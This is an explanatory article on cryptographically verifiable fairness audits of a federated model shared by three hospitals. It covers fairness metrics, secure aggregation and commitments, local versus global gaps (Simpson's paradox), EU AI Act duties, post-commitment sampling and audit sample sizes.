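# Verifiable fairness auditing in federated learning with homomorphic encryption and secure aggregation

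## The audit problem: a shared model, separate data and sensitive attributes

Federated learning lets several organisations train one machine-learning model together. Each organisation keeps its records on its own computers and sends out only numbers computed from them. *FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) names healthcare, finance and recommender systems as fields adopting it.

A fairness audit of such a model checks whether it treats demographic groups alike, for instance patients of different ethnic origin. The auditor needs to know how the model's predictions are distributed across the groups, and often how they compare with medical or financial outcomes. The organisations chose federated learning to avoid sharing these kinds of data. Cryptographic techniques can be used to compute the audit result while hiding each organisation's data, but showing an outsider that the result is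 correct requires additional techniques.

### A training round, and the question after the last one

Suppose three hospitals want to predict which patients will need readmission within thirty days of discharge. Patients the model flags get a place in a follow-up programme, so a positive prediction is a benefit. Each hospital is a *party* (many papers write "client"). In each round, a server called the *aggregator* sends all three the current model. Each hospital trains the model a little further on its own records and sends back the updated parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The aggregator averages the three sets, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more records, and the average becomes the model for the next round. When training ends, all three hospitals hold the same model. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues,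 2026) describes the same process for networks of devices, where the raw data stay on each device and only parameters are sent.

Zhang and colleagues use the term global fairness for a model's disparity between groups across all parties' data, which here means the patients of all three hospitals. Local fairness is the disparity between groups within one party's data. The two can differ when the hospitals serve different populations. A hospital network may care about both, since each hospital uses the model on its own patients and answers to its own legal requirements. A hospital can calculate its local score alone but not the global one, and even the local score means little if the hospital has only a handful of patients from some group.

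Leaving group membership out of a model's inputs does not guarantee that the model treats groups fairly. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach ineffective because other features can predict the missing attribute, as a postcode and a preferred language together may do. Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Justice*, describe the resulting conflict. A model builder should not look at a sensitive attribute, to avoid treating people differently because of it, but someone has to look at it to check whether decisions still fall harder on one group.

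### Two definitions of fairness, and why they conflict

$G$ is the patient's group ($a$ or $b$), $Y$ is the true outcome (1 if the patient came back within thirty days, 0 if not), and $\hat{Y}$ is the model's prediction (1 if it flags the patient).

Demographic parity requires that the model flag the same share of each group. The demographic parity gap measures how far a model is from that:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{DP}} = \left|\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b)\right|$$

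Equalized odds, which Hardt and his co-authors introduced, compares only people with the same true outcome. Among patients who did come back, the model should flag the same share of each group (equal true positive rates). Among patients who did not, it should also flag the same share of each group (equal false positive rates). The equalized odds gap is the larger of the two differences:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{EO}} = \max_{y\in\{0,1\}} \left|\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a, Y=y) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b, Y=y)\right|$$

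A weaker version, equal opportunity, looks at true positive rates alone.

Some rules use a ratio where these formulas use a difference. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) treats demographic parity as related to, but stricter than, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The choice between a ratio and a difference matters when rates are low. Selection rates of 10% and 2% differ by 0.08, as do rates of 80% and 72%, but the first pair fails the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 20%, while the second passes with 90%.

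The two criteria conflict whenever the outcome is more common in one group. Suppose 30% of the patients in group $a$ and 20% of those in group $b$ come back. A perfect predictor flags exactly these patients, so its equalized odds gap is 0 but its demographic parity gap is 0.10. Hardt and his co-authors give this as one of their main objections to demographic parity, since it rules out the perfect predictor.

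The conflict does not depend on perfection. If $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ that comes back, the model flags a share $\mathrm{TPR}_g\,p_g + \mathrm{FPR}_g\,(1-p_g)$ of that group, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Equalized odds makes these rates the same for both groups, so the difference in shares comes to

$$(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,(p_a-p_b)$$

With a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, the gap in the example is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The gap is zero only if the two groups return at the same rate, or if the model flags returning patients as often as other patients and so has no predictive value.

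Someone therefore has to choose a metric, and the choice is a value judgement. Hardt and colleagues also object to demographic parity because a model can satisfy it by selecting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) also leans towards equalized odds, with an exception for predictions meant to serve as affirmative action. But equalized odds assumes that the recorded outcome is accurate. If patients in group $b$ stay away from hospital because they live far from one or fear the bill, their recorded readmissions understate their need, and a model can satisfy equalized odds while also underestimating it. *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter, explores many moral reasons for objecting to differences between groups, and these may not all favour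 the same metric. Since a cryptographic protocol can compute either metric, the hospitals and the auditor should agree on one before they see any results, so that nobody can pick the more flattering one.

Both metrics are what Hardt and colleagues call "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on group, outcome and prediction. This makes a private audit feasible. Each of the three has two possible values, so the auditor needs only the number of people in each of eight combinations, with no diagnoses, ages or access to the model's internals. Obliviousness also limits what any such audit can find. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations can have identical statistics of this kind, and so be indistinguishable to the auditor, yet differ in how the attributes, features and outcomes depend on one another, so that intuition might call one fair and the other unfair.

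### Who takes part and who might cheat

An audit involves the parties, the aggregator and an *auditor*, who needs to be convinced of the result. The auditor can be a regulator, an outside body or the hospitals themselves.

Kilbertus and colleagues, in an early cryptographic treatment of fairness checks, consider a setting slightly different from the federated one. A single company, the modeler, owns a secret model. Individual users hold their own sensitive attributes and send them in encrypted form to the modeler and a regulator, who run the check jointly. In the federated case, the hospitals already know their patients' attributes, and all of them have the model. Each hospital wants to hide its own table of counts, because a small count can identify a person and because the table shows how that hospital's patients fare.

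Security claims depend on how the participants are assumed to behave. An *honest-but-curious* participant follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A *malicious* participant may do anything, such as sending false numbers or announcing a total that it never computed. Participants of either kind may also collude by pooling what they know. Protocols that withstand only honest-but-curious participants are more efficient, and papers often consider only that case. For example, Kilbertus and colleagues prove their training protocol secure against "semi-honest" (honest-but-curious) adversaries, assuming that the modeler and regulator do not collude.

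This assumption is weaker than usual in a fairness audit because the hospitals want their model to pass, and the company that runs the aggregator may want the same. Mukhtiar and colleagues describe an attack called EAB-FL in which malicious parties upload training updates that increase the model's bias against a chosen group while preserving its overall usefulness. An accuracy figure would not expose this attack, and a party that carried it out would also have good reason to falsify its audit counts.

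Four tools recur in the protocols:

- *Secure aggregation* shows the aggregator the sum of the parties' inputs and no single input. In its usual form each party adds a random mask to its number, and the masks cancel in the sum.
- *Homomorphic encryption* lets someone add encrypted numbers, and in some schemes multiply them, without decrypting them. The holder of the key can then decrypt the result alone.
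- A *commitment* is a value that a party publishes in order to fix a secret. Nobody can read the secret from it, and the party cannot change the secret afterwards.
- A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. A hospital could use one to show that a committed count lies between 0 and 5,000.

### Auditing a model versus training a fairer one

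Much of the literature on fairness in federated learning does not concern audits, and some of it does not concern demographic groups. Mukhtiar and colleagues list seven notions of fairness in the field. Several concern whether each party gets a chance to take part, whether the model works equally well for each party, and whether rewards match contributions. A paper can report that a model is fair in one of these senses without showing whether it treats women and men alike.

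Many of the works that deal with demographic groups try to change the model. FairFed, one of the methods in the same survey, has each party score the current model on its own data in every round, then shifts the weights in the average towards parties whose local scores agree with the global one. *FedFACT* builds fairness limits into training or corrects the predictions afterwards. These methods may well lower the gap, but the researchers who report a small gap measured it in their own experiments, with access to the data. Their results are evidence about the method, but they don't show a regulator how fair a particular model is when three hospitals use it on patients whose records the regulator may not see.

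Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish three tasks. *Certification* checks whether a given model meets a fairness condition on a given data set, and *training* produces a model that meets the condition. *Decision verification* addresses the case where a modeler passes certification with one model and then secretly uses another. The regulator keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of the certified model, and a person who doubts a decision can have the regulator check that the certified model would have decided the same. Kilbertus and colleagues concede that no simple technical measure prevents the swap. A challenge detects it only where the two models would disagree. An audit of a federated model is certification in this sense, and it has the same problem of tying the certificate to the model in use.

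### What the law asks

In the European Union, the main text is Article 10 of the AI Act, which covers data for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 10*, an online edition of the consolidated law, requires developers of these systems to examine their training, validation and test data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law (paragraph 2(f)). They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases (paragraph 2(g)). The article names neither demographic parity nor equalized odds and sets no threshold. Measuring the finished model's gaps on test data is a sensible way to look for bias, but Article 10 gives no basis for passing a gap of 0.05 and failing one of 0.10. Paragraph 3 suits federated learning because a combination of data sets may meet the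 required statistical properties even if no single set does.

A planned European technical standard on managing bias may eventually fill in the detail. The German standards body DIN's entry for it, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), still lists it as a draft, dated November 2026.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them, citing delays in standards and national authorities. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. Annex I includes the law on medical devices, so the later date applies if the hospitals' model counts as a medical device that needs third-party assessment.

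The same regulation moved the rules on using sensitive data for bias checks into a new Article 4a, which already applies. Providers of high-risk systems may process "special categories" of personal data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must use state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures, and other parties must not receive or access the data. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* lists the special categories, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. The omission of sex and age makes little difference to the three hospitals, since a readmission is health data whichever group the patient belongs to.

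Article 4a's ban on access by others means that hospitals cannot run an audit under it by sending their patient records to one office that calculates the totals. This is a legal reason to compute on encrypted or masked totals instead. However, Article 4a does not mention such totals, and whether sending one counts as transmitting the underlying data is a question of legal interpretation.

### Secret inputs and a correct result

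Suppose the hospitals use secure aggregation to add their counts, and one of them reports twice as many correctly flagged patients in group $b$ as it really had. The masks still cancel, so the aggregator obtains a normal-looking sum, and the gap between groups looks smaller than it is. In an open audit, another hospital might have noticed the odd figure, but here the mask hides it. The aggregator can also announce a total other than the one it obtained, and the hospitals cannot detect the change because each knows only its own input.

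Secrecy of the inputs and correctness of the result are thus separate properties, and a protocol can have either without the other. If the hospitals published their counts, anyone could check the addition, but nothing would be secret. The counts could also still be invented, so a correct result has to meet three conditions. The announced total must be the sum of what the hospitals sent. Each contribution must be a possible set of counts, with no negative numbers and no more patients than the hospital has. The counts must also come from running the agreed model on the agreed patients. Ordinary secure aggregation keeps each hospital's counts secret but gives the auditor no way to verify any of these conditions.

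## Which counts to collect, and why local fairness scores cannot be averaged

Each hospital contributes eight *audit counts*, one for each combination of group, true outcome and prediction. In *FACT*, Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020) arrange these counts into one table of right and wrong predictions per group and show that most published definitions of group fairness are simple functions of the counts.

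### Add first, then divide

It is easier to index the counts if the groups are called 0 and 1 instead of $a$ and $b$. Let $n_k(g,y,\hat y)$ be the number of people at hospital $k$ who belong to group $g$, have true outcome $y$ and received prediction $\hat y$. Adding over the hospitals gives the pooled count $N(g,y,\hat y)=\sum_k n_k(g,y,\hat y)$. The share of group $g$ that the model flags is then

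$$\mathrm{PR}_g=\frac{N(g,1,1)+N(g,0,1)}{N(g,1,1)+N(g,1,0)+N(g,0,1)+N(g,0,0)}$$

and the true and false positive rates are

$$\mathrm{TPR}_g=\frac{N(g,1,1)}{N(g,1,1)+N(g,1,0)},\qquad \mathrm{FPR}_g=\frac{N(g,0,1)}{N(g,0,1)+N(g,0,0)}$$

The demographic parity gap is $|\mathrm{PR}_0-\mathrm{PR}_1|$. The equalized odds gap is the larger of $|\mathrm{TPR}_0-\mathrm{TPR}_1|$ and $|\mathrm{FPR}_0-\mathrm{FPR}_1|$.

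Every term in these fractions is a sum over the hospitals, so the protocol only needs to be able to add hidden numbers. The auditor can read the totals and do the divisions afterwards.

Demographic parity doesn't depend on the true outcome, so it needs only four counts per hospital: the flagged and unflagged patients in each group. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol called CryptoFair-FL, whose aggregation algorithm collects these four counts. The paper also defines the equalized odds gap, but it can't be calculated from these counts because they don't include which patients came back.

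The table grows with more than two groups or outcomes. *Fair Enough* (2023) gives its size as $G \times C^2$ for $G$ groups and $C$ classes, and recommends publishing the whole table so that readers can derive many metrics from it. *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) argues for comparing whole tables across groups, partly to stop evaluators from cherry-picking a metric. A private audit has a reason to collect fewer totals, because each one may reveal something about the patients. If the hospitals and the auditor have agreed to measure only demographic parity, with two groups and two outcomes, they should collect four counts instead of eight.

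### Three hospitals with no gap, and a pooled gap of 16 points

The table gives invented counts for the three hospitals, and the remaining cells follow by subtraction. In group 0 at Hospital 1, for example, the model missed 500 − 440 = 60 patients who returned and correctly left unflagged 300 − 40 = 260 who did not.

| Hospital | Group | People | Returned ($Y=1$) | Returned and flagged | Flagged but did not return | Share flagged | TPR | FPR |
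|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 800 | 500 | 440 | 40 | 60% | 88% | 13.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 125 | 110 | 10 | 60% | 88% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 0 | 200 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 20% | 60% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 800 | 200 | 120 | 40 | 20% | 60% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 0 | 500 | 200 | 160 | 40 | 40% | 80% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 500 | 200 | 160 | 40 | 40% | 80% | 13.3% |
| All | 0 | 1,500 | 750 | 630 | 90 | 48% | 84.0% | 12.0% |
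| All | 1 | 1,500 | 525 | 390 | 90 | 32% | 74.3% | 9.2% |

Within each hospital, all three rates are the same for both groups, so every local gap is zero. Across the network, the model flags 720 of 1,500 patients in group 0 (48%) and 480 of 1,500 in group 1 (32%), a demographic parity gap of 16 points. The true positive rates differ by 9.7 points and the false positive rates by 2.8, so the equalized odds gap is 9.7 points.

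The pooled gap arises because the two groups go to different hospitals. More than half of group 0 goes to Hospital 1, where the model flags most patients, and more than half of group 1 goes to Hospital 2, where it flags fewest. A group's pooled rate is an average of the hospitals' rates, weighted by where that group's patients are. For group 0 this gives

$$\tfrac{800}{1500}\cdot 60\% + \tfrac{200}{1500}\cdot 20\% + \tfrac{500}{1500}\cdot 40\% = 48\%$$

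For group 1 the first two weights change places, and the result is 32%.

This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of a data set disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a college that has two departments. One admits 20% of both its female and male applicants, and the other admits 80% of both. But 90 of the 100 women apply to the stricter department and 90 of the 100 men apply to the more lenient one, so the college admits 26% of the women and 74% of the men.

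Weighting the local scores differently does not help, since any weighted average of three zeros is zero. Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, no linear combination of local gaps gives the global gap. They also prove that the global gap can be arbitrarily large when every local gap is zero, and that the reverse can happen too. Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, give an example of the reverse in which a model approves loans for all men and no women at one lender, and for all women and no men at another. If the lenders are equally large and have the same mix of customers, the model approves half of all men and half of all women, so the global gap is zero even though the average local gap is 100 points.

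Sometimes a local score is undefined. If a hospital has no returning patients from one group, its true positive rate for that group is zero divided by zero. In such cases, *FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) substitutes a comparison of local and global accuracy. An audit based on pooled counts needs no substitute, because the hospital can send zeros.

Ezzeldin and colleagues use a number for each hospital that does add up to the global gap. The hospitals first add up the size of each group across the network, and all of them learn the two totals. Each hospital then divides its number of flagged patients in each group by that group's network-wide total and subtracts one result from the other. Hospital 1 gets 480/1,500 − 120/1,500 = +0.24, Hospital 2 gets 40/1,500 − 160/1,500 = −0.08, and Hospital 3 gets 0. The sum is 0.16, the correct gap. The hospitals must keep the signs until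 they have added the numbers. This method discloses less than pooling all the counts, but the auditor learns only a difference and cannot calculate the ratio that the four-fifths rule requires.

Local scores are a better guide when the parties' populations are alike. Wang and colleagues show that if no local gap exceeds $\alpha$, the global gap is at most $\alpha+\beta$, where $\beta$ measures how much the parties differ. For demographic parity,

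$$\beta=\max_k\left|\frac{r_k}{r}-1\right|$$

where $r_k$ is the number of people in group 0 for each person in group 1 at hospital $k$, and $r$ is the same ratio for the whole network. If the network is evenly split and no hospital is more uneven than 52 to 48, $\beta$ is at most 0.083, so the global gap can exceed the largest local gap by at most 8.3 points. In the example, Hospital 1 has four patients of group 0 for each one of group 1. That makes $\beta$ equal to 3, or 300 points, and the bound rules nothing out.

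### When to ask for the global gap, and when for the local one

Zhang and colleagues would call the example locally fair but globally unfair. Whether the local or the global result matters depends on who provides the benefit and who is accountable for it.

The global gap is the right measure if the network runs one follow-up programme with one budget, or if a regulator is assessing the shared model as a product. By this measure, group 1 gets a third fewer places relative to its size. Part of this reflects need, since 50% of group 0 came back, compared with 35% of group 1. But need is a weaker explanation for the gap in true positive rates, which compares only patients who came back. The model misses 40% of these patients at Hospital 2 and 12% at Hospital 1. It works worse at the hospital that most of group 1 uses, and no hospital could discover this from its own figures.

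The local gap is the right measure if each hospital runs its own programme and must treat its own patients alike. A good global score does not guarantee that local gaps are small. *Achieving Fairness Across Local and Global Models in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a model that favours younger patients at one hospital and older patients at another, and so looks fair overall. An auditor who sees only pooled counts cannot detect this. A hospital would have to reveal its counts, or prove something about them, to convince an outsider that its local gap is small.

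Hamman and Dutta make the relation between the two measures exact. They use mutual information, which is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Global disparity is the information that a prediction gives about a person's group. Local disparity is the information it gives to someone who already knows which party the person belongs to. Both split into parts that cannot be negative:

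$$\text{global}=\text{unique}+\text{redundant},\qquad \text{local}=\text{unique}+\text{masked}$$

Unique disparity is information about group membership that the prediction provides but the party does not. Redundant disparity is information that either one provides alone. Masked disparity is information that appears only when the two are considered together, as with the two lenders. In the hospital example, the local disparity is zero, so its unique and masked parts are also zero and the global disparity is entirely redundant. Asking each hospital to remove its local gap would therefore not reduce the global disparity.

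### Groups defined by several attributes

The same kind of cancellation can happen between attributes. Suppose there are two ethnic groups, and the four combinations of sex and ethnicity are equal in size. The model flags 50% of the women in group 0 and of the men in group 1, but only 30% of the men in group 0 and of the women in group 1. It then flags 40% of women, 40% of men and 40% of each ethnic group, so separate audits of sex and ethnicity find no gap. This problem is known as "fairness gerrymandering" (Kim, Lee and colleagues, *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, 2025). To find it, an auditor has to count each intersectional group, such as women in group 1, separately.

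With $K$ yes-or-no attributes there are $2^K$ such groups. Each needs four counts, so every hospital must supply $4\cdot 2^K$ numbers: 8 for one attribute, 64 for four and more than a million for eighteen. Most of the groups may be empty or nearly so. In a data set Kim and colleagues use, with 1,994 communities and eighteen attributes, only 1,180 of the 262,144 possible groups occur, and 1,175 of those contain at most 1% of the data, or 19 communities. In their census data, with 48,842 people and four attributes, all sixteen groups occur and only two contain at most 1% of the data.

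A rate based on a handful of people is coarse. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses a version of the same census data with 228 groups, which contain about 20 people on average, about five of whom have a positive true outcome. With five such people, one changed prediction moves the true positive rate by 20 percentage points. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) concludes that it is not enough to treat each intersection as a new attribute and apply the usual methods. A larger data set does not necessarily solve the problem because, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes, the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Small groups also need more noise, relative to their size, to protect the people in them.

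A practical compromise is to audit all single attributes, but only those intersections above a minimum size. Kim and colleagues do this when they train models, and also include all pairs of attributes. New York City allows something similar in its required bias audits of automated hiring tools. These must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and their intersections, but CIO Dive reports that the auditor may leave out a category with less than 2% of the data. The summary must then justify the exclusion and give the number of applicants in the category.

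At the start of a federated audit, nobody knows the pooled size of each group. A group with 30 patients at each of three hospitals may look too small locally, yet it has 90 patients across the network. The hospitals can first add up the group sizes, then drop or merge small groups by a rule agreed beforehand, and only then collect the other counts.

### What to settle before anyone counts

An analyst with all the records can repeat a calculation under different assumptions, but in a private audit each repetition means running the protocol again and revealing another set of totals. The auditor also cannot tell from a total whether the hospitals counted different things. The hospitals and the auditor therefore need to write down several choices in advance.

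One is the decision threshold. Most models produce a score, and a patient gets a positive prediction if the score is above the threshold. Suppose every patient in group 0 scores 0.51 and every patient in group 1 scores 0.49. With a threshold of 0.5 the demographic parity gap is 100 points, and with 0.4 or 0.6 it is zero. Anyone who can choose the threshold after seeing the scores can therefore largely determine the result. Ali and colleagues use 0.5. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* points out that this is the best threshold if the scores are accurate probabilities and both kinds of error are equally harmful, which is doubtful for readmissions, where missing a patient may do far more harm than making an unnecessary phone call. In the audit, each hospital should compute its counts with the threshold it uses in practice, even if the thresholds differ. For tools that score candidates, the New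 York rules, as American Legal Publishing reproduces them, compare each person's score with the median of the full sample. A federated audit could not copy this directly, because the hospitals would first have to compute the median jointly.

The hospitals also need to define groups identically, including a rule for patients whose group they do not know. A sample table in the New York rules leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or ethnicity and states that number below the results. Hospitals can do the same by adding a count of unknowns. Without this count, a hospital could improve its figures by classifying patients who worsen them as unknown, and the auditor would have no record of those patients.

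The true outcome also needs a precise definition. "Readmitted within thirty days" leaves open whether to count planned operations or returns to a different hospital, and how to treat patients who die in the meantime. These choices can change the result considerably. Suppose that 50 more of Hospital 2's patients in group 1, none of them flagged, were readmitted to a hospital outside the network. If they are counted as readmitted, group 1's true positive rate falls from 390/525 to 390/575, or 67.8%, and the equalized odds gap rises from 9.7 to 16.2 points. The demographic parity gap stays the same.

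The audit also needs a tolerance, the largest gap that still passes, and a precise statement of what it applies to. With a tolerance of 10 points, the example fails on demographic parity and passes on equalized odds. The demographic parity result also depends on how the gap is measured. The example fails when the groups are compared with each other, because they differ by 16 points. Some definitions, including the one that Zhang and colleagues use, instead compare each group with the whole population. The model flags 40% of all patients, and each group is 8 points from that rate, so the example passes. Kim and colleagues also multiply this distance by the group's share of the population, which reduces it to 4 points here and makes almost any gap in a very small group look negligible. An audit that also covers local fairness needs further limits. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated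 Learning* (2025) sets one tolerance for the network and a separate one for each party.

The law offers little help in choosing the limit. New York City's law requires no specific action whatever a bias audit finds, according to DCWP, the city's consumer and worker protection department. The four-fifths rule supplies a limit, which the example fails because 32% is only two thirds of 48%. But *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* criticises the rule for lacking a statistical basis, so that it can miss real disparities and report false ones. The rule's official standing is also uncertain. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House for review a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring. The hospitals and the auditor also have to decide how their limit allows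 for sampling error, because a measured gap of 9.7 points does not establish that the true gap is below 10.

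## Drawing the audit sample after the model is fixed

The counts in the example describe 3,000 patients whom the hospitals have already discharged, but an auditor mostly wants to know how the model will treat future patients. The counts are evidence about that only if nobody used the 3,000 patients' records to build or choose the model, and if those patients resemble future ones.

Choosing a model with a data set is enough to make that data set unreliable for auditing the model. Suppose the hospitals train twenty candidate models, each with a true demographic parity gap of 6 points, and keep the one with the smallest gap on a data set with 1,500 people per group. Chance typically moves each measured gap up or down by about 1.8 points. If the twenty errors are independent, the luckiest model looks about 3.4 points better than it is, so the hospitals report a gap of 2.6 points. The gap on new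 patients is still 6 points, although nobody cheated. In practice the effect is smaller, because models tested on the same people share part of their error. Training fits a model to the data more closely than selection does, because it adjusts every parameter to the records.

An outside auditor can sometimes avoid the problem by bringing its own test data. In a federation, though, the hospitals that trained the model also hold the records. Data from a fourth hospital would be independent of the model, but it would not reproduce the distribution of the two groups across these three hospitals, which caused the 16-point gap.

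### Commit, sample, prove

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, show that a certificate based on data known beforehand need not hold on fresh data from the same population. They propose a protocol template for a model provider, who may be malicious, and an honest-but-curious auditor:

1. The provider sends the auditor a commitment to the model.
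2. The auditor draws records at random from the population and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model passes the fairness test on those records.

The auditor draws the records after the provider can no longer change the model, so the records are independent of the model, whatever the provider did during training.

To call such a protocol secure, Luck and colleagues require the usual guarantees of commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, plus two properties that concern the verdict:

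- *Completeness*: a model that is fair enough passes, except with a small probability.
- *Relaxed knowledge soundness*: a model that misses even a somewhat looser requirement fails with high probability.

The looser requirement is necessary because no finite sample can separate a true gap of 5 points from one of 5.01.

For demographic parity, let $t$ be the largest true gap that should pass, and let $\delta$ be a margin of error for each group's rate. The model passes if its measured gap is at most $t+2\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, implies that the measured rate of a group with $n$ people is off by $\delta$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2n\delta^2}$. If both rates are off by less than $\delta$, the gap is off by less than $2\delta$. A model with a true gap of at most $t$ then passes, and a model with a true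 gap above $t+4\delta$ fails. With $n_{\min}$ people in the smaller group, the probability of wrongly failing the fair model, or of wrongly passing the unfair one, is at most

$$4e^{-2n_{\min}\delta^2}$$

Luck and colleagues prove that any standard commitment scheme and zero-knowledge proof system works. A cheating provider succeeds with probability at most this bound plus the proof system's error. A pass therefore supports the claim that the true gap is at most $t+4\delta$, not $t$.

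### Who draws the patients, and when

The hospitals cannot adopt the template unchanged, because in the template the model is secret and both sides see the audit records. Here all three hospitals know the model, and the auditor is not allowed to see the records. The auditor therefore has to set a rule for drawing patients and let the hospitals apply it.

When training ends, the hospitals fix everything that affects a prediction, including the decision thresholds and input preprocessing, and publish a commitment to it. The auditor then chooses a sample from a period after that date, such as all discharges in March and April. Nobody can have trained on those discharge records, because they did not exist yet. The hospitals can do the counts for demographic parity as soon as the period ends. Equalized odds also requires the outcomes, so for that they must wait until thirty days after the last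 discharge.

Equalized odds is harder to measure on live patients because the follow-up programme can change their outcomes. If it works, some patients whom the model correctly flagged will not return, and the hospitals will record them as false positives. The hospitals can prevent this by running the model during the audit period without acting on its predictions, but this delays the programme.

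Using old records is quicker, but they are harder to trust. Each hospital could set some aside and commit to them before training, and the auditor could publish a random number after the model commitment to select which of them to audit. The random number stops a hospital from picking favourable patients out of the reserve, but it doesn't show that the hospital kept the reserve out of training.

Within each group, the sample must also draw from each hospital in proportion to the number of that group's patients it treats. If every hospital in the example contributed 500 patients from each group, the model would flag 40% of both groups in the sample, and the audit would miss the 16-point gap. The auditor can take more people from a small group to measure its rate precisely, as long as the hospital proportions within that group stay the same.

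The security proof assumes that the auditor draws the records. In the federation, a hospital could leave out inconvenient patients or invent others, so the hospitals need to commit to the model and also provide separate proofs about their counts.

Once the hospitals have seen a sample, they should use new patients to certify any other model, including a retrained version of the same one. Luck and colleagues give auditors three alternatives to reusing a sample: collect fresh data regularly, hide the audit data from the provider with further cryptography, or audit continuously on users' data. Hiding the data is hardly possible here, since each hospital knows its own patients. One sample can still serve several metrics for the same model if the hospitals and the auditor chose the metrics beforehand and allow for the extra chances of error.

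Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely, even if each audit samples fresh patients. If the hospitals submit five models in turn, each with a true gap exactly at the limit and a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^5$, or 23%. The auditor can limit the number of attempts or require 99% confidence for each of the five. A certificate also needs an expiry date, because the result applies to future patients only while they resemble those in the sample.

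### How many patients an audit needs

In the example, 1,500 people per group give the demographic parity gap a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times0.52}{1500}+\frac{0.32\times0.68}{1500}}\approx 0.018$$

or about 1.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 16, from about 12.5 to 19.5 points, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. This treats the patients as independent draws, so someone whom the hospitals discharged three times should count once.

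The equalized odds result is less certain because the true positive rates come only from patients who returned, 750 in group 0 and 525 in group 1. The difference is 9.7 points, with a standard error of 2.3 and an interval from 5.1 to 14.3. Because this interval includes values above and below the 10-point tolerance, the sample can't establish whether the true difference is within it.

Showing that a gap is small takes many more people than showing that a large one exists. Suppose the limit is 5 points, the true gap is 3, and the model flags about half of each group. To certify the model with one-sided 95% confidence, the measured gap must be at least 1.645 standard errors below 5. For the model to have an 80% chance of passing, that cut-off must be 0.842 standard errors above 3. The 2 points between the true gap and the limit must therefore equal 2.487 standard errors. With $n$ people per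 group and rates near 50%, the standard error is $\sqrt{2\times0.5\times0.5/n}$, so

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 2\times0.5\times0.5}{(0.05-0.03)^2}\approx 7{,}700$$

The model then passes if its measured gap is below about 3.7 points. Giving a model with a true gap of 4 points the same chance of passing would take four times as many people, about 31,000 per group. If a group makes up a tenth of all patients, a simple random sample must include 77,000 patients to reach 7,700 from that group.

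The bound that Luck and colleagues use requires a much larger sample. If $t$ is 3 points and $t+4\delta$ is 5, then $\delta$ is half a point, and keeping the bound at 5% takes about 87,600 people per group. Part of the increase comes from holding the risk of failing a good model to 5% instead of 20%, which would raise the earlier figure to 13,500. The rest arises because the bound holds for any rates and any sample size. The earlier calculation relies on the normal approximation, which is reasonable with thousands of people per group and rates near 50%.

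### When the records do not state a person's group

These calculations assume that the hospitals know which group each patient belongs to, but many organisations do not have this information. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. LinkedIn tried to correct statistically for differences between members who answered and those who did not. The corrected figures pointed in the right direction, but their size was hard to calibrate, and each AI system would have needed its own correction.

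Refusal distorts the measured gap when it depends on both the group and the prediction. Suppose all patients in group 0 state their ethnicity. In group 1, 80% of flagged patients do so but only 40% of the others, because staff ask again when they enrol someone in the follow-up programme. Among the 792 patients recorded in group 1, 384 are flagged, or 48.5%, and the measured gap shrinks from 16 points to half a point. A larger sample would repeat the error. The problem is visible in the number of patients whose ethnicity is unknown, which is 708, including 96 who were flagged. Depending on how those patients divide between the groups, the true gap could be anything from 24 points in favour of group 0 to 20 points in favour of group 1.

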